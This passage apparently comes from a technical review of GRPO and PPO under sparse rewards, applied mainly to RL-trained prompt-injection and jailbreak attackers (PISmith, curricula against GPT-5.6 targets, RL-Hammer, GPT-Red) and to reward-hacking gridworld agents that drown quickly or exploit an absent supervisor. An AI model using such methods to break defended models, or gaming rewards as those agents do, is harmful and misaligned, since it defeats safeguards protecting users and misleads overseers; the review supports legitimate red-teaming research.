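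A large weight on one rollout is also risky if the reward is wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) distinguishes successes reached by reasoning from those reached another way, such as by a lucky guess, and GRPO gives both the same weight. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) finds that one false success distorts the advantages of the whole group, most severely when nearly all of its rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If an attacker has s = 0.001 and the judge wrongly passes one failure in a thousand, about half of all rewarded rollouts would be false successes. When a group's only success is false, its entire update comes from the judge's error.

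### PPO's value function

PPO doesn't group rollouts, so it can learn from a single success anywhere in the batch. But if batch after batch contains only zero rewards, its value function eventually learns to predict zero everywhere. A failed rollout's reward then matches the prediction, so its advantage is zero and it contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

Until the value function reaches that point, its errors produce small advantages unrelated to success. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. In a batch without successes, this turns the errors into full-sized updates in arbitrary directions.

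When a rollout finally succeeds, its advantage is close to +1, while the failures' advantages are still close to 0. As the value function approaches the true success rate s, the positive and negative advantages balance, as they do in GRPO. For example, if s = 0.001 and a batch of 1,000 rollouts has one success, the success has an advantage of +0.999 and each of the 999 failures has an advantage of −0.001.

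PPO can learn very little from its first success about the early actions that made it possible. It commonly uses a setting, λ, that reduces an action's credit for each step between the action and the reward, unless the value function has already learned to predict the reward. With λ = 0.95 and a value function that predicts zero, an action 100 steps before the reward gets about 0.6% of the credit that the last action gets.

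### Clipping and rare actions

Once a rare action has earned a reward, clipping limits how quickly PPO and GRPO can make it common. With a clip range of 0.2, a batch that raises the action's probability to the clip limit multiplies it by 1.2. An action with a probability of 0.001 needs 35 such batches in a row to pass one half and about 38 to approach certainty (1.2^38 is about 1,000), while an action that starts at 0.5 needs only four to approach certainty.

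In practice, the increases are unlikely to come in a row. If the policy visits the relevant state 1,000 times in a batch, there is a 37% chance that it never samples an action with probability 0.001, in which case that action's probability gets no direct increase.

The probability ratio can still exceed the clip's limit, however. When the ratio of a well-rewarded action passes 1.2, the clip removes the gradient from that sample but does not push the ratio back. A large step can carry the ratio well past 1.2 before the clip takes effect, and updates based on other samples can raise it further because they change the same parameters. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so an implementation that uses each batch for only one update never clips.

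Language-model training usually applies the clip to each token, which makes it much looser for a whole output. If an output needs ten particular tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its overall probability is also about 0.001, but four full-size increases to each token's probability would make the output nearly certain. The clip is therefore a much more serious obstacle when success depends on a single very unlikely token than when it depends on many moderately likely ones.

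*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that raising only the upper limit eases or even reverses the loss of variety during training, while allowing larger decreases in probability makes the loss worse. With an upper limit of 1.28, an action that starts at a probability of 0.001 needs 28 increases instead of 38.

### How entropy collapses

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

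H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy, H, is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) estimates how an update changes entropy, using a formula that contains the factor log π(a) + H, where π(a) is the probability of action a. Because of this factor's sign, a small increase in an action's score lowers entropy if the action's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below.

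Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewarding the common option, which is above the threshold of 0.72, narrows the policy, but rewarding the rare one at first makes the policy more varied. A rare success therefore does not immediately cause collapse.

Repeatedly rewarding the same pattern narrows the policy. The first success raises the probability of every token in the rollout, including tokens that did not contribute to the success. Later batches contain more outputs like it, and some of these succeed on the same or similar prompts. Once the pattern is common, each further reward lowers entropy. Because probabilities must sum to 1, other approaches lose probability even though the policy may never have tried them. Yin and colleagues describe the same loop in attackers, where GRPO overfits to the few attacks that happened to work.

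Eventually the rollouts in a group become so similar that they nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, and the gradient disappears. For example, the policy's most common approach to a prompt might always fail, while other approaches succeed once in 500 attempts. If the policy uses other approaches in half its attempts, s = 0.001 and about one in 63 groups of 16 is informative. If collapse cuts that share to 1%, only about one in 3,100 groups is informative. The policy is then much less likely to sample the successes that would shift it toward the other approaches.

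In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. This is a single run, but controlled comparisons point to the same mechanism. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages caused the most severe entropy collapse, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found the same difference between successful and failed samples.

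These results complicate the case for giving rare successes more weight. The failures that supposedly dilute a success also help preserve variety, so a multiplier on successes alone should hasten collapse unless something counteracts it. PISmith pairs its multiplier with an entropy bonus. But when rewards are nearly all zero, an entropy bonus can dominate training and make the text incoherent, so Yin and colleagues apply theirs only when entropy falls below a threshold.

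### Why the KL penalty does not prevent collapse

The KL penalty might seem to guard against collapse because it contains an entropy term. In the form that GRPO uses, it splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

Reducing the first part increases the policy's entropy. The second part, the *cross-entropy*, is large when the policy produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, so reducing it pulls the policy towards the reference model's typical outputs. Yin and colleagues argue that this pull is harmful in red teaming because the reference is a general-purpose model with little information about effective attacks. Their GRPO baseline kept the penalty, but the policy's entropy still collapsed.

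*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), however, concludes that in theory a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the exact optimum under the penalty gives every action some probability, provided the reference model does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this optimum, which multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under a 0-or-1 reward, every successful output is multiplied by the same amount, so the optimum keeps different kinds of success in the same proportions as in the reference model.

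The proof concerns the optimum, though, and the penalty pushes the policy only weakly towards it. Suppose the reference model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, with approach A accounting for 90% of the successes and approach B for 10%. A policy that always succeeds and keeps this mix has a KL divergence of 6.91 from the reference model, compared with 7.01 for one that always succeeds using only A. With β = 0.1, abandoning B therefore lowers the objective by only about 0.01, where a success is worth 1. Random variation in which approach appears in a batch can easily outweigh this difference, and once B stops appearing, no sample shows that it works.

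A stronger penalty discourages changes to the policy more, including those that would raise the success rate. With β = 1, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β), or about 2.7, so a success rate of one in 1,000 cannot reach three in 1,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as opposing a pressure that comes from the reward objective, which is why it needs careful tuning.

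### Is GRPO suited to sparse rewards?

Two papers on automated attacks recommend GRPO for sparse rewards. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states that GRPO's comparisons within a group effectively address reward sparsity. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) calls GRPO "well-suited for sparse reward settings" because the ordering of rewards within a group gives a useful signal even when all the rewards are low.

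This is correct if the rewards differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards hardly matters. Eight rewards of 0.01 and eight of 0.02 produce advantages of −1 and +1, the same as eight zeros and eight ones. But sixteen rewards of zero produce advantages of zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid it by adding other scores to the reward.

One of these scores comes from a second language model, which estimates the probability that each new attempt is more effective than the best one so far. Two failed attempts can therefore receive different rewards. Another score measures whether the target still completed the user's original task. It also makes rewards differ between failures, but those differences don't show which attack came closer to working.

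Chen and colleagues tested the comparison score and GRPO training separately on a set of banking tasks, with a limited number of attempts per task. Against GPT-5-nano, the harder of two targets, the full method succeeded on 36.57% of tasks, compared with 25.00% without the comparison score. Sampling from an untrained attacker succeeded on 19.44% with the score and 17.36% without it. GRPO training therefore added about 17 percentage points with the score and about 8 without it. On the easier target, removing the score lowered the full method's success rate only from 97.69% to 95.14%.

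The smaller gain on GPT-5-nano shows that GRPO can still learn something without the comparison score. However, the untrained attacker already succeeded on a sixth of the tasks, so GRPO had successes to learn from at the start.

Graded rewards introduce their own errors. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences, so it still makes a full-sized update when every attempt fails and the comparison scores vary only by chance. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding scores can also give a correct output a negative advantage. For example, an attack that succeeds but disrupts the user's task may score below the average of failed attacks that leave the task intact.

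*Jailbreak-R1* changes its rewards during training. An initial stage rewards attempts for staying on topic and for differing from the others in the group, without querying the target. Failures can therefore receive different rewards, but the attacker learns only to be relevant and varied. In the final stage, every failed attack receives zero reward, so a group with no successes gives no more signal than it would under a plain 0-or-1 reward.

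The choice of targets makes success less rare in that stage. Guo and colleagues trained three versions of the target to be less safe and began with the weakest. Beforehand, they also fine-tuned the main version of their attacker on 2,000 examples. A version without those examples still succeeded on 31% of test prompts against Claude 3.5, compared with 36% for the main version, but it also trained against the weakened targets.

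Guo and colleagues argue that PPO gets too little signal from sparse rewards, and that advantages for individual tokens are hard to estimate because variety is a property of whole outputs. The difficulty of estimating token advantages is a reason to prefer GRPO when the reward includes variety, but the lack of signal affects GRPO equally whenever all the rewards in a group are zero.

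## Experiments that train language models with GRPO on rare rewards

The size of GRPO's update can be calculated for a given set of rollouts, but only a training run shows which rollouts a language model goes on to produce. If the reward curve stays flat, the run may have failed in either of two ways. In a *discovery failure*, the model never produces the highest-reward output, so training can't reinforce it. In a *retention failure*, the model produces that output, but training then makes it less likely. Changing how updates weight the rollouts can fix a retention failure but not a discovery failure. Small artificial tasks help distinguish the two, because the experimenter knows the best policy and can check whether the model ever follows it.

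### Grid puzzles in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on their own text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. They used GRPO with groups of four to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Besides the reward, some puzzles have a hidden score that measures what the puzzle's designer wanted and that the model never receives.

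The clearest discovery failure occurred in Island Navigation, where the reward and the hidden score are the same. The agent loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. Walking to the goal scores about 45. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water instead, apparently mistaking it for the goal. An agent that drowns quickly loses fewer points than one that wanders, so when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives the quickest drowning a positive advantage. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs reached the goal and came close to the maximum score, which suggests that the model could learn the route once it had found it.

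A purely sparse reward would have barely changed the policy. The step penalty made some failures in every group score higher than others, and GRPO turned a difference of a few points between the best and worst into a full-sized update in the wrong direction.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several fixes. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state, which gives each step its own advantage. It learned the same policies as GRPO on Island Navigation and on Absent Supervisor, another of the puzzles. Per-step advantages can separate good moves from bad ones within a batch, but the batches did not contain the better route. On Absent Supervisor, a prompt telling the model to consider unexplored regions delayed the usual result without changing it, and showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.

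An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 made no difference on the three puzzles where GRPO had failed, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the bonus varying individual tokens, when these puzzles require the model to commit to a different route for many steps. The same distinction between variety in actions and variety in states appears in the theory on long chains.

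Çağatan and Zhao describe all these results as exploration failures, but two of the puzzles are weak evidence for that. One is Boat Race, in which the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress round the track. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models never sampled the policy of completing laps. They stepped back and forth over a single arrow, for a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the puzzle, but its reward was only 24, with a hidden score of 48. If the episodes had the same length in both experiments, the rewards would have given GRPO almost no basis for favoring laps, even if the trained models had sampled them.

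In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile, and it loses points for doing so only while a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40, roughly the maximum by the study's estimate, and a hidden score of about 25. More exploration could hardly have raised that reward, so the problem is which behavior is rewarded.

### A path that appears and then disappears

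Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, built a task in which the highest reward is easy to find. GPT-2-small, an early and very small language model, moves down a binary tree by choosing left or right four times, which gives 16 possible paths. One path earns +1. Paths that start the same way but end elsewhere earn a negative reward, and all others earn +0.7. If the model chose at random, 64% of groups of 16 sampled paths would include the best one.

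In one version, every other path that shares at least its first step with the best path earns −1. Models trained with GRPO produced the best path early on, but none of the five runs produced it in the last 50 of 250 training steps.

Eight paths share the best path's first step and seven of them earn −1, so a random continuation from there averages −0.75, while the other half of the tree gives a reward of +0.7. Taking the first step towards the best path raises the average reward only if the model then completes the path more than 85% of the time, since 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Until the model is that reliable, making the first step less likely raises the average reward, so GRPO loses the best path by following the gradient correctly.

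Sullivan and Koller attribute part of the problem to tokens that many rollouts share. If eight rollouts in a group begin with the same token, their advantages add up in the update to that token. A token near the end of a path may appear in only one or two rollouts. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that are identical up to that point. The first step then changes more slowly relative to later ones, so the model has more time to learn the rest of the path before it stops producing the first step.

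In the version described above, the best path made up 75% of the outputs at the end of training with λ-GRPO, although one of the five runs still lost it. Across all six versions of the task, the average share ranged from 36% to 75% with λ-GRPO and from 0% to 40% with GRPO. At five times the learning rate, neither algorithm settled on the best path in any version.

Rewards in the tree are not rare, because most paths give high rewards. Under a 0-or-1 reward, the opening of a lone success does not lose probability in this way. In a group of 16, the success has an advantage of +3.87, which outweighs the −0.26 from each failure that shares its opening, unless all fifteen do, in which case the total is zero. When a group contains several successes, an opening can lose probability if it leads to success less often than the group's average. The danger is therefore greatest for an attacker that already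 has a fairly reliable approach, because training may discard the beginning of a better one before the attacker has learned to finish it.

Rollouts in the same group often share openings. When Sullivan and Koller trained a model on mathematics problems with groups of six rollouts, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap between rollouts. In their tests on five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, though many of the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty.

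### Training an attacker against a defended model

The attacker-training experiments mostly concern *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a document or web page redirects the model that reads it. For *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the attacker. The main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist planted instructions. Training made ten passes through 100 question-answering examples, with 15 attempts per example in each pass, or 15,000 queries to the target in total. The attacker then made ten attempts at each case in 13 benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attempt had worked.

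With standard GRPO, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training while the attacker's entropy fell. The trained attacker succeeded in 5% of attempts and broke 13% of cases within ten attempts. Training did not begin from a complete cold start, since the improved method learned from the same initial model with the same number of queries. At a 1% success rate, 15,000 attempts would have produced about 150 successes and made about 140 of the 1,000 groups informative.

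PISmith's entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Its coefficient is 0.01 when nothing succeeds, falls steadily to 0.001 as the average reward rises to 0.5, and stays there. The bonus applies only while entropy is below 0.5. The extra weight on successful rollouts also fades as success becomes more common, and disappears at an average reward of 0.5. Yin and colleagues tested each change separately:

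| Training method | Successful attempts, average of 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The extra weight adds 4 percentage points to standard GRPO but 30 points with the entropy bonus. This makes sense because extra weight on successes does little for an attacker that has almost stopped finding them. The two fixes depend on each other, although Yin and colleagues call the problems orthogonal.

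The entropy bonus's own contribution is less certain. The standard GRPO run kept the KL penalty and PISmith dropped it, so the comparison between 5% and 57% combines two changes. If the version with only the extra weight also lacked the penalty, its 9% would suggest that dropping the penalty has little effect by itself.

It is also unclear why the extra weight helps so much, since standard GRPO already balances a lone success against the failures in its group. A larger advantage changes the policy more after each success, and a higher learning rate might give some of the same benefit. Comparing the versions with separately tuned learning rates would test this.

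Standard GRPO does much better against weaker targets. Yin and colleagues also used InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can make a tool-using model take one wrong action. The attackers succeeded in the following shares of attempts:

| Target | Standard GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |
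| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |

RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses GRPO. It trains the attacker against a defended and an undefended model simultaneously, so some rollouts earn a reward from the start. It almost matches PISmith on InjecAgent. On the 13 other benchmarks it succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with PISmith's 87%, and on one set of questions about long documents it succeeded in 1%, compared with 61%. In that set, the user instructs the target to output only the answer, which makes the target harder to divert. Training against an undefended model may reward attacks that fail under such restrictions.

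A language model judges success on the 13 benchmarks, so an attacker could score well with outputs that merely satisfy the judge. AgentDojo, another benchmark in *PISmith*, checks whether the target has changed a simulated environment, for example by transferring the correct amount of money. PISmith succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini, 64% against GPT-4.1-nano and 24% against GPT-5-nano. The best of six fixed attacks succeeded in 23%, 20% and 2%. The success rate against GPT-5-nano later rose to 52% when Yin and colleagues added more varied training tasks, so some of the original shortfall came from narrow training data and not from the strength of the target.

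### DAPO, EPO and other ways to keep a signal

DAPO's *dynamic sampling*, which replaces uninformative groups, suits reasoning problems, where many prompts are neither trivial nor impossible for the current model. If an attacker succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, however, filling a batch with 64 informative groups of 15 rollouts each would take about 64,000 attempts on average, more than four times PISmith's whole training budget.

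EPO, another 2025 method, controls entropy across whole rollouts, not just token by token. A related method, AEPO, holds entropy at a fixed target level. Yin and colleagues argue that a fixed level does not suit an attacker, which needs a lot of variety until it finds a working approach and less afterward. An attacker has no general abilities to preserve, so it can tolerate large swings in entropy that would harm a model that has to keep reasoning well on many kinds of problem.

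This argument explains why the bonus should change during training, but not why it works for PISmith and fails on the grid puzzles. Both studies used a coefficient of 0.01, at least when PISmith's reward is near zero, though it may not have the same effect in both because their implementations differ. The results more likely differ because the model's usual output is closer to a success in PISmith than in the grid puzzles. A moderately different wording may be enough to break Meta-SecAlign-8B, whereas an agent in a grid has to make a series of different moves. Extra variety at each token is much more likely to produce such a wording than such a series of moves.

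### When every attempt fails

PISmith fails against stronger targets. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues used it to train the same 4-billion-parameter attacker directly against each of two frontier models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. They trained on one part of AgentDyn, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, and tested on all 560 cases with ten attempts each. Neither attacker succeeded on any attempt. RL-Hammer, which also trained against an undefended model, had no successes either.

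Neither of PISmith's fixes can make up for a missing reward, because the extra weight multiplies an advantage of zero and the entropy bonus varies the output without favoring changes that are more likely to succeed.

The paper's remedy is *curriculum learning*, which starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. The tasks stay the same, but the targets become more robust at each stage. Each stage uses PISmith to further train the attacker from the previous stage. Against the less robust of the two frontier models, the final attacker succeeded in 69.6% of single attempts and broke 93.8% of cases within ten attempts. Against the other model, the rates were 18.3% and 45.0%.

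Formally, the curriculum requires a minimum share of groups to be informative at the start of every stage, so ordering targets by difficulty is not enough. In practice, Yin and colleagues freeze the attacker, run it against candidate targets, and choose the most robust one that it sometimes succeeds against. If it never succeeds against any candidate, the curriculum needs a different target.

The choice of first target strongly affected the results in two experiments. A two-stage curriculum with a well-chosen first target broke 87.5% of cases against the less robust frontier model, while a curriculum of the same length with a weaker first target broke 1.4%. In the second experiment, the attacker learned to beat the weak target, but its attacks almost never worked on the next one.

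For the more robust frontier model, Yin and colleagues measured success rates before the last stage of training. An attacker that had skipped an intermediate stage failed in all 1,800 attempts, and further training raised its success rate on the full benchmark to only 0.9%. An attacker that had completed the intermediate stage started at 1.9% and reached 18.3% after further training.

The attacker's initial successes, 1.9% of attempts, were concentrated in a small number of cases. If every case had the same 1.9% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would have broken about 17% of cases, but the attacker broke only 6.1%. Most groups at the start of the final stage must therefore have contained no success, and GRPO with PISmith's changes still learned from the few that did. What the attacker learned also helped it succeed on two parts of the benchmark that it had not trained on.

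The other attacker's results suggest that it received a little signal, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it never received any to start from. After training, it succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on the same part of the benchmark where it had earlier failed 1,800 times in a row. A policy with a 1.2% success rate would almost never fail that many times in a row, so training had improved it, and it probably found some successes during training. The boundary between a sparse reward and a cold start therefore depends on the training budget as well as the target.

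An attacker that has learned to beat a strong target is a better starting policy for attacking other models. Without further training, the final attacker from the curriculum broke between 21.8% and 95.4% of cases against six other models. The untrained attacker had broken none against five of them and 0.2% against the sixth. Further training against that sixth model raised the curriculum attacker's single-attempt success rate from 14.2% to 61.9%. In the theory's terms, the curriculum improves coverage, and some of that improvement carries over to targets it did not include.

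The curriculum attacker also succeeded in 2.9% of attempts against the most robust GPT-5.6 model. By the paper's test, that model should be a suitable next target, but Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against it, so this prediction remains untested.

*XRPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for reasoning problems, changes the prompt rather than the difficulty of the task. When every rollout on a problem scores zero, XRPO adds worked examples to the context to steer the model towards different attempts. This can help when the model has solved similar problems elsewhere in the training set. An attacker that fails on every prompt has no successes of its own to use, so the examples would have to come from an easier target, another attacker or a person.

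### Self-play at OpenAI

A company that owns both the attacker and the target can train them together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by *self-play* alongside a varied population of defending models, which learned at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

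Self-play works like a self-adjusting curriculum. The defenders become harder to beat as the attacker improves, but the attacker can still find some successes as long as it keeps up. Training against many defenders also discourages the attacker from specialising in one defender's weaknesses. Both sides begin as strong reasoning models, so the attacker starts with far better coverage than a 4-billion-parameter model is likely to have.

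This attacker, like the one OpenAI trained against its browser agent, can test and revise drafts before submitting a final version, which makes the reward less sparse. If each draft had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker that tried up to 50 drafts would find a working one about 40% of the time. If that draft worked again when submitted, about 40% of rollouts would succeed, compared with 1% if the attacker submitted its first draft untested. Each rollout would require up to 50 queries.

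The attacker can do better than independent guessing because it also learns from each response. Wallace and colleagues tested a frozen attacker and found that revising drafts in sequence produced more successes than the same number of separate attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries. The defender tool can also return the defender's token probabilities and comments from judge models, which may show which failed drafts came close to succeeding.

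Wallace and colleagues report that the attacker kept adapting as the defenders improved and found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from a public competition. They report using compute on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, the model family that includes the targets in *Climbing the Hill*. A much smaller attacker still broke two of those models, so the self-play attacker had not found all their weaknesses.

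OpenAI has disclosed the structure of GPT-Red's self-play loop, the conditions for earning a reward and the tools available to the attacker. But as Yin and colleagues note in *Climbing the Hill*, it has released neither the model nor the details of its training recipe. OpenAI describes the training loop only as updating both sides with reinforcement learning, which could mean PPO, GRPO or another algorithm. GPT-Red is good evidence that reinforcement learning can train a capable attacker when the setup supplies frequent rewards, but weaker evidence about policy gradients in particular.

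### Query costs and shared authors

Queries to the target are often the main cost of training an attacker, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number. *PISmith* does this for its most important comparison. Yin and colleagues give the following counts for the 13 benchmarks, which contain 1,700 cases:

| Method | Training queries | Test queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 15,000 | 17,000 | 5% |
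| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 17,000 | 48% |
| PAIR | 0 | 74,460 | 16% |
| TAP | 0 | 82,110 | 11% |
| Strategy-based search | 0 | 194,140 | 21% |

PAIR, TAP and the strategy-based search use the same 4-billion-parameter model, without training it, to write an attack for each case and revise it after seeing the target's response. Extra queries can't explain PISmith's advantage over standard GRPO, and PISmith beat RL-Hammer with half as many training queries.

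Whether PISmith uses fewer queries than the search methods depends on the number of cases. PISmith needs 15,000 queries before its first test and then ten per case, while the search methods average between 44 and 114 per case. PISmith therefore uses fewer queries in total than the strategy-based search after about 140 cases, and fewer than PAIR after about 440. For a red team with only a few dozen cases, searching would take fewer queries, although it succeeded much less often in these tests.

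*Climbing the Hill* does not match the number of queries between direct and staged training. Its best attacker trained in three stages, while the direct attackers trained in one. The comparison between two curricula of equal length is more informative because they differ only in the target of the first stage. The difference between 87.5% and 1.4% is too large for a modest difference in queries to explain. A direct run with as many queries as all three stages combined would show whether the curriculum is necessary or only greatly reduces the number of queries needed.

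The attacker studies are also not fully independent. *PISmith* and *Climbing the Hill* share three authors, an attacker model and a training algorithm. *Climbing the Hill*'s report that PISmith scored zero is more credible because it comes from PISmith's own developers, but the evidence for the curriculum's benefits comes from one small attacker and one algorithm. Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo co-authored both the RL-Hammer and *GPT-Red* papers. The grid and tree experiments come from separate groups and use different models, but neither has a defended target or a reward that is almost always zero.

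## Why training settles on one kind of success, and rewards for variety

An attacker can break its target on every attempt using the same method each time. Policy gradients make this likely because they maximize expected reward, which does not depend on whether the successful attacks differ.

### Two failures with equal rewards

Suppose a target has two weaknesses. The attacker's initial policy exploits weakness A in one of every 100 attempts and weakness B in one of every 10,000, and either success earns a reward of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each attempt as a choice among three options: A, B, and everything else, which fails.

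A and B have the same advantage, 1 − s, but the softmax gradient also scales with an option's probability, so at the start A's score rises 100 times as fast. Following the exact gradient gives these values:

| Success rate | Probability of B | Successes with A for each success with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | about 980 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | about 9,750 |
| 99.9% | 0.00003 | about 31,000 |

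B becomes more likely at first because training shifts probability from failures to both kinds of success. Later, probability also shifts from B to A. Nothing in the objective prevents this, since a policy that uses only A earns the same reward as one that alternates between A and B.

Real training adds sampling error. At the start, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains about ten successes with A and has a 9.5% chance of containing even one with B. GRPO also gives a success with B less weight later in training, as more of the other attempts succeed with A. In a group of 16, a success with B gets an advantage of +3.87 if the other attempts all fail, +1 if seven of them succeed with A, and zero if all fifteen do.

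*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same self-reinforcing cycle in mathematical reasoning. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models converge on a small set of rigid reasoning patterns, so the policy doesn't always narrow to a single solution. A small set is still poor coverage for a red team if the target has many weaknesses.

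### Does training extend what the base model can do?

Researchers on reasoning have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

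pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate it, an experimenter samples n attempts, with n at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@256 measures how many problems a model solves at least occasionally. The two can move in opposite directions. A model that solves every problem in a set 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If training makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, both figures become 50%.

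Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models typically caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

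| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model solved far more problems on the first attempt, but about 43 fewer within 256 attempts (pass@256). Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss afterwards. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the same test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. PPO matched the base model at 69.2%, so early in training this loss can be slight or absent.

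Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what its trained version can do. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, because a model given many attempts is more likely to guess a correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

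When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy equalled the base model's, it still fell behind the base model at high k. Entropy collapse therefore explains only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

"Bounded" is too strong for this evidence. As with the 64 attempts per problem in Big-Math, 256 failed attempts can't show whether a model can never solve a problem or solves it only rarely. In the results that Yue and colleagues list for part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that was not among the 23 the base model solved.

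*ProRL*, the best-known reply from 2025, argued that longer training on a wider range of tasks extends what a model can solve. *BroRL* (2025) proposed sampling many more rollouts for each prompt instead. Its analysis shows that an update can reduce the total probability of correct answers through outputs that the batch did not sample, and that this effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. In a simulation, large groups eliminated these losses. When Yue and colleagues had earlier raised the group size from 8 to 32 in an actual model, pass@k improved only slightly, and the base model still overtook the trained one.

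Chen and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An overall decline in pass@256 can hide gains on individual problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved.

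The reason, on their account, is that most updates go to problems where pass@256 has no room to grow. The benefit of a small increase in p is

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

which is 256 at p = 0 and practically zero at p = 1/8. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a problem with even one success in eight attempts as nearly finished. This suits mathematics problems of moderate difficulty better than attacks on a strong target. If an attacker with p = 0.001 has one lucky success, its pass@256 is only 23%.

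They also trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from those groups, because subtracting the group's mean from identical rewards leaves zero. Their method kept the reward of −1 for every failed attempt, so each update made the sampled failures less likely and shifted probability to other outputs. Failures alone can therefore move a model away from what it has tried, but they give no information about which alternatives would succeed.

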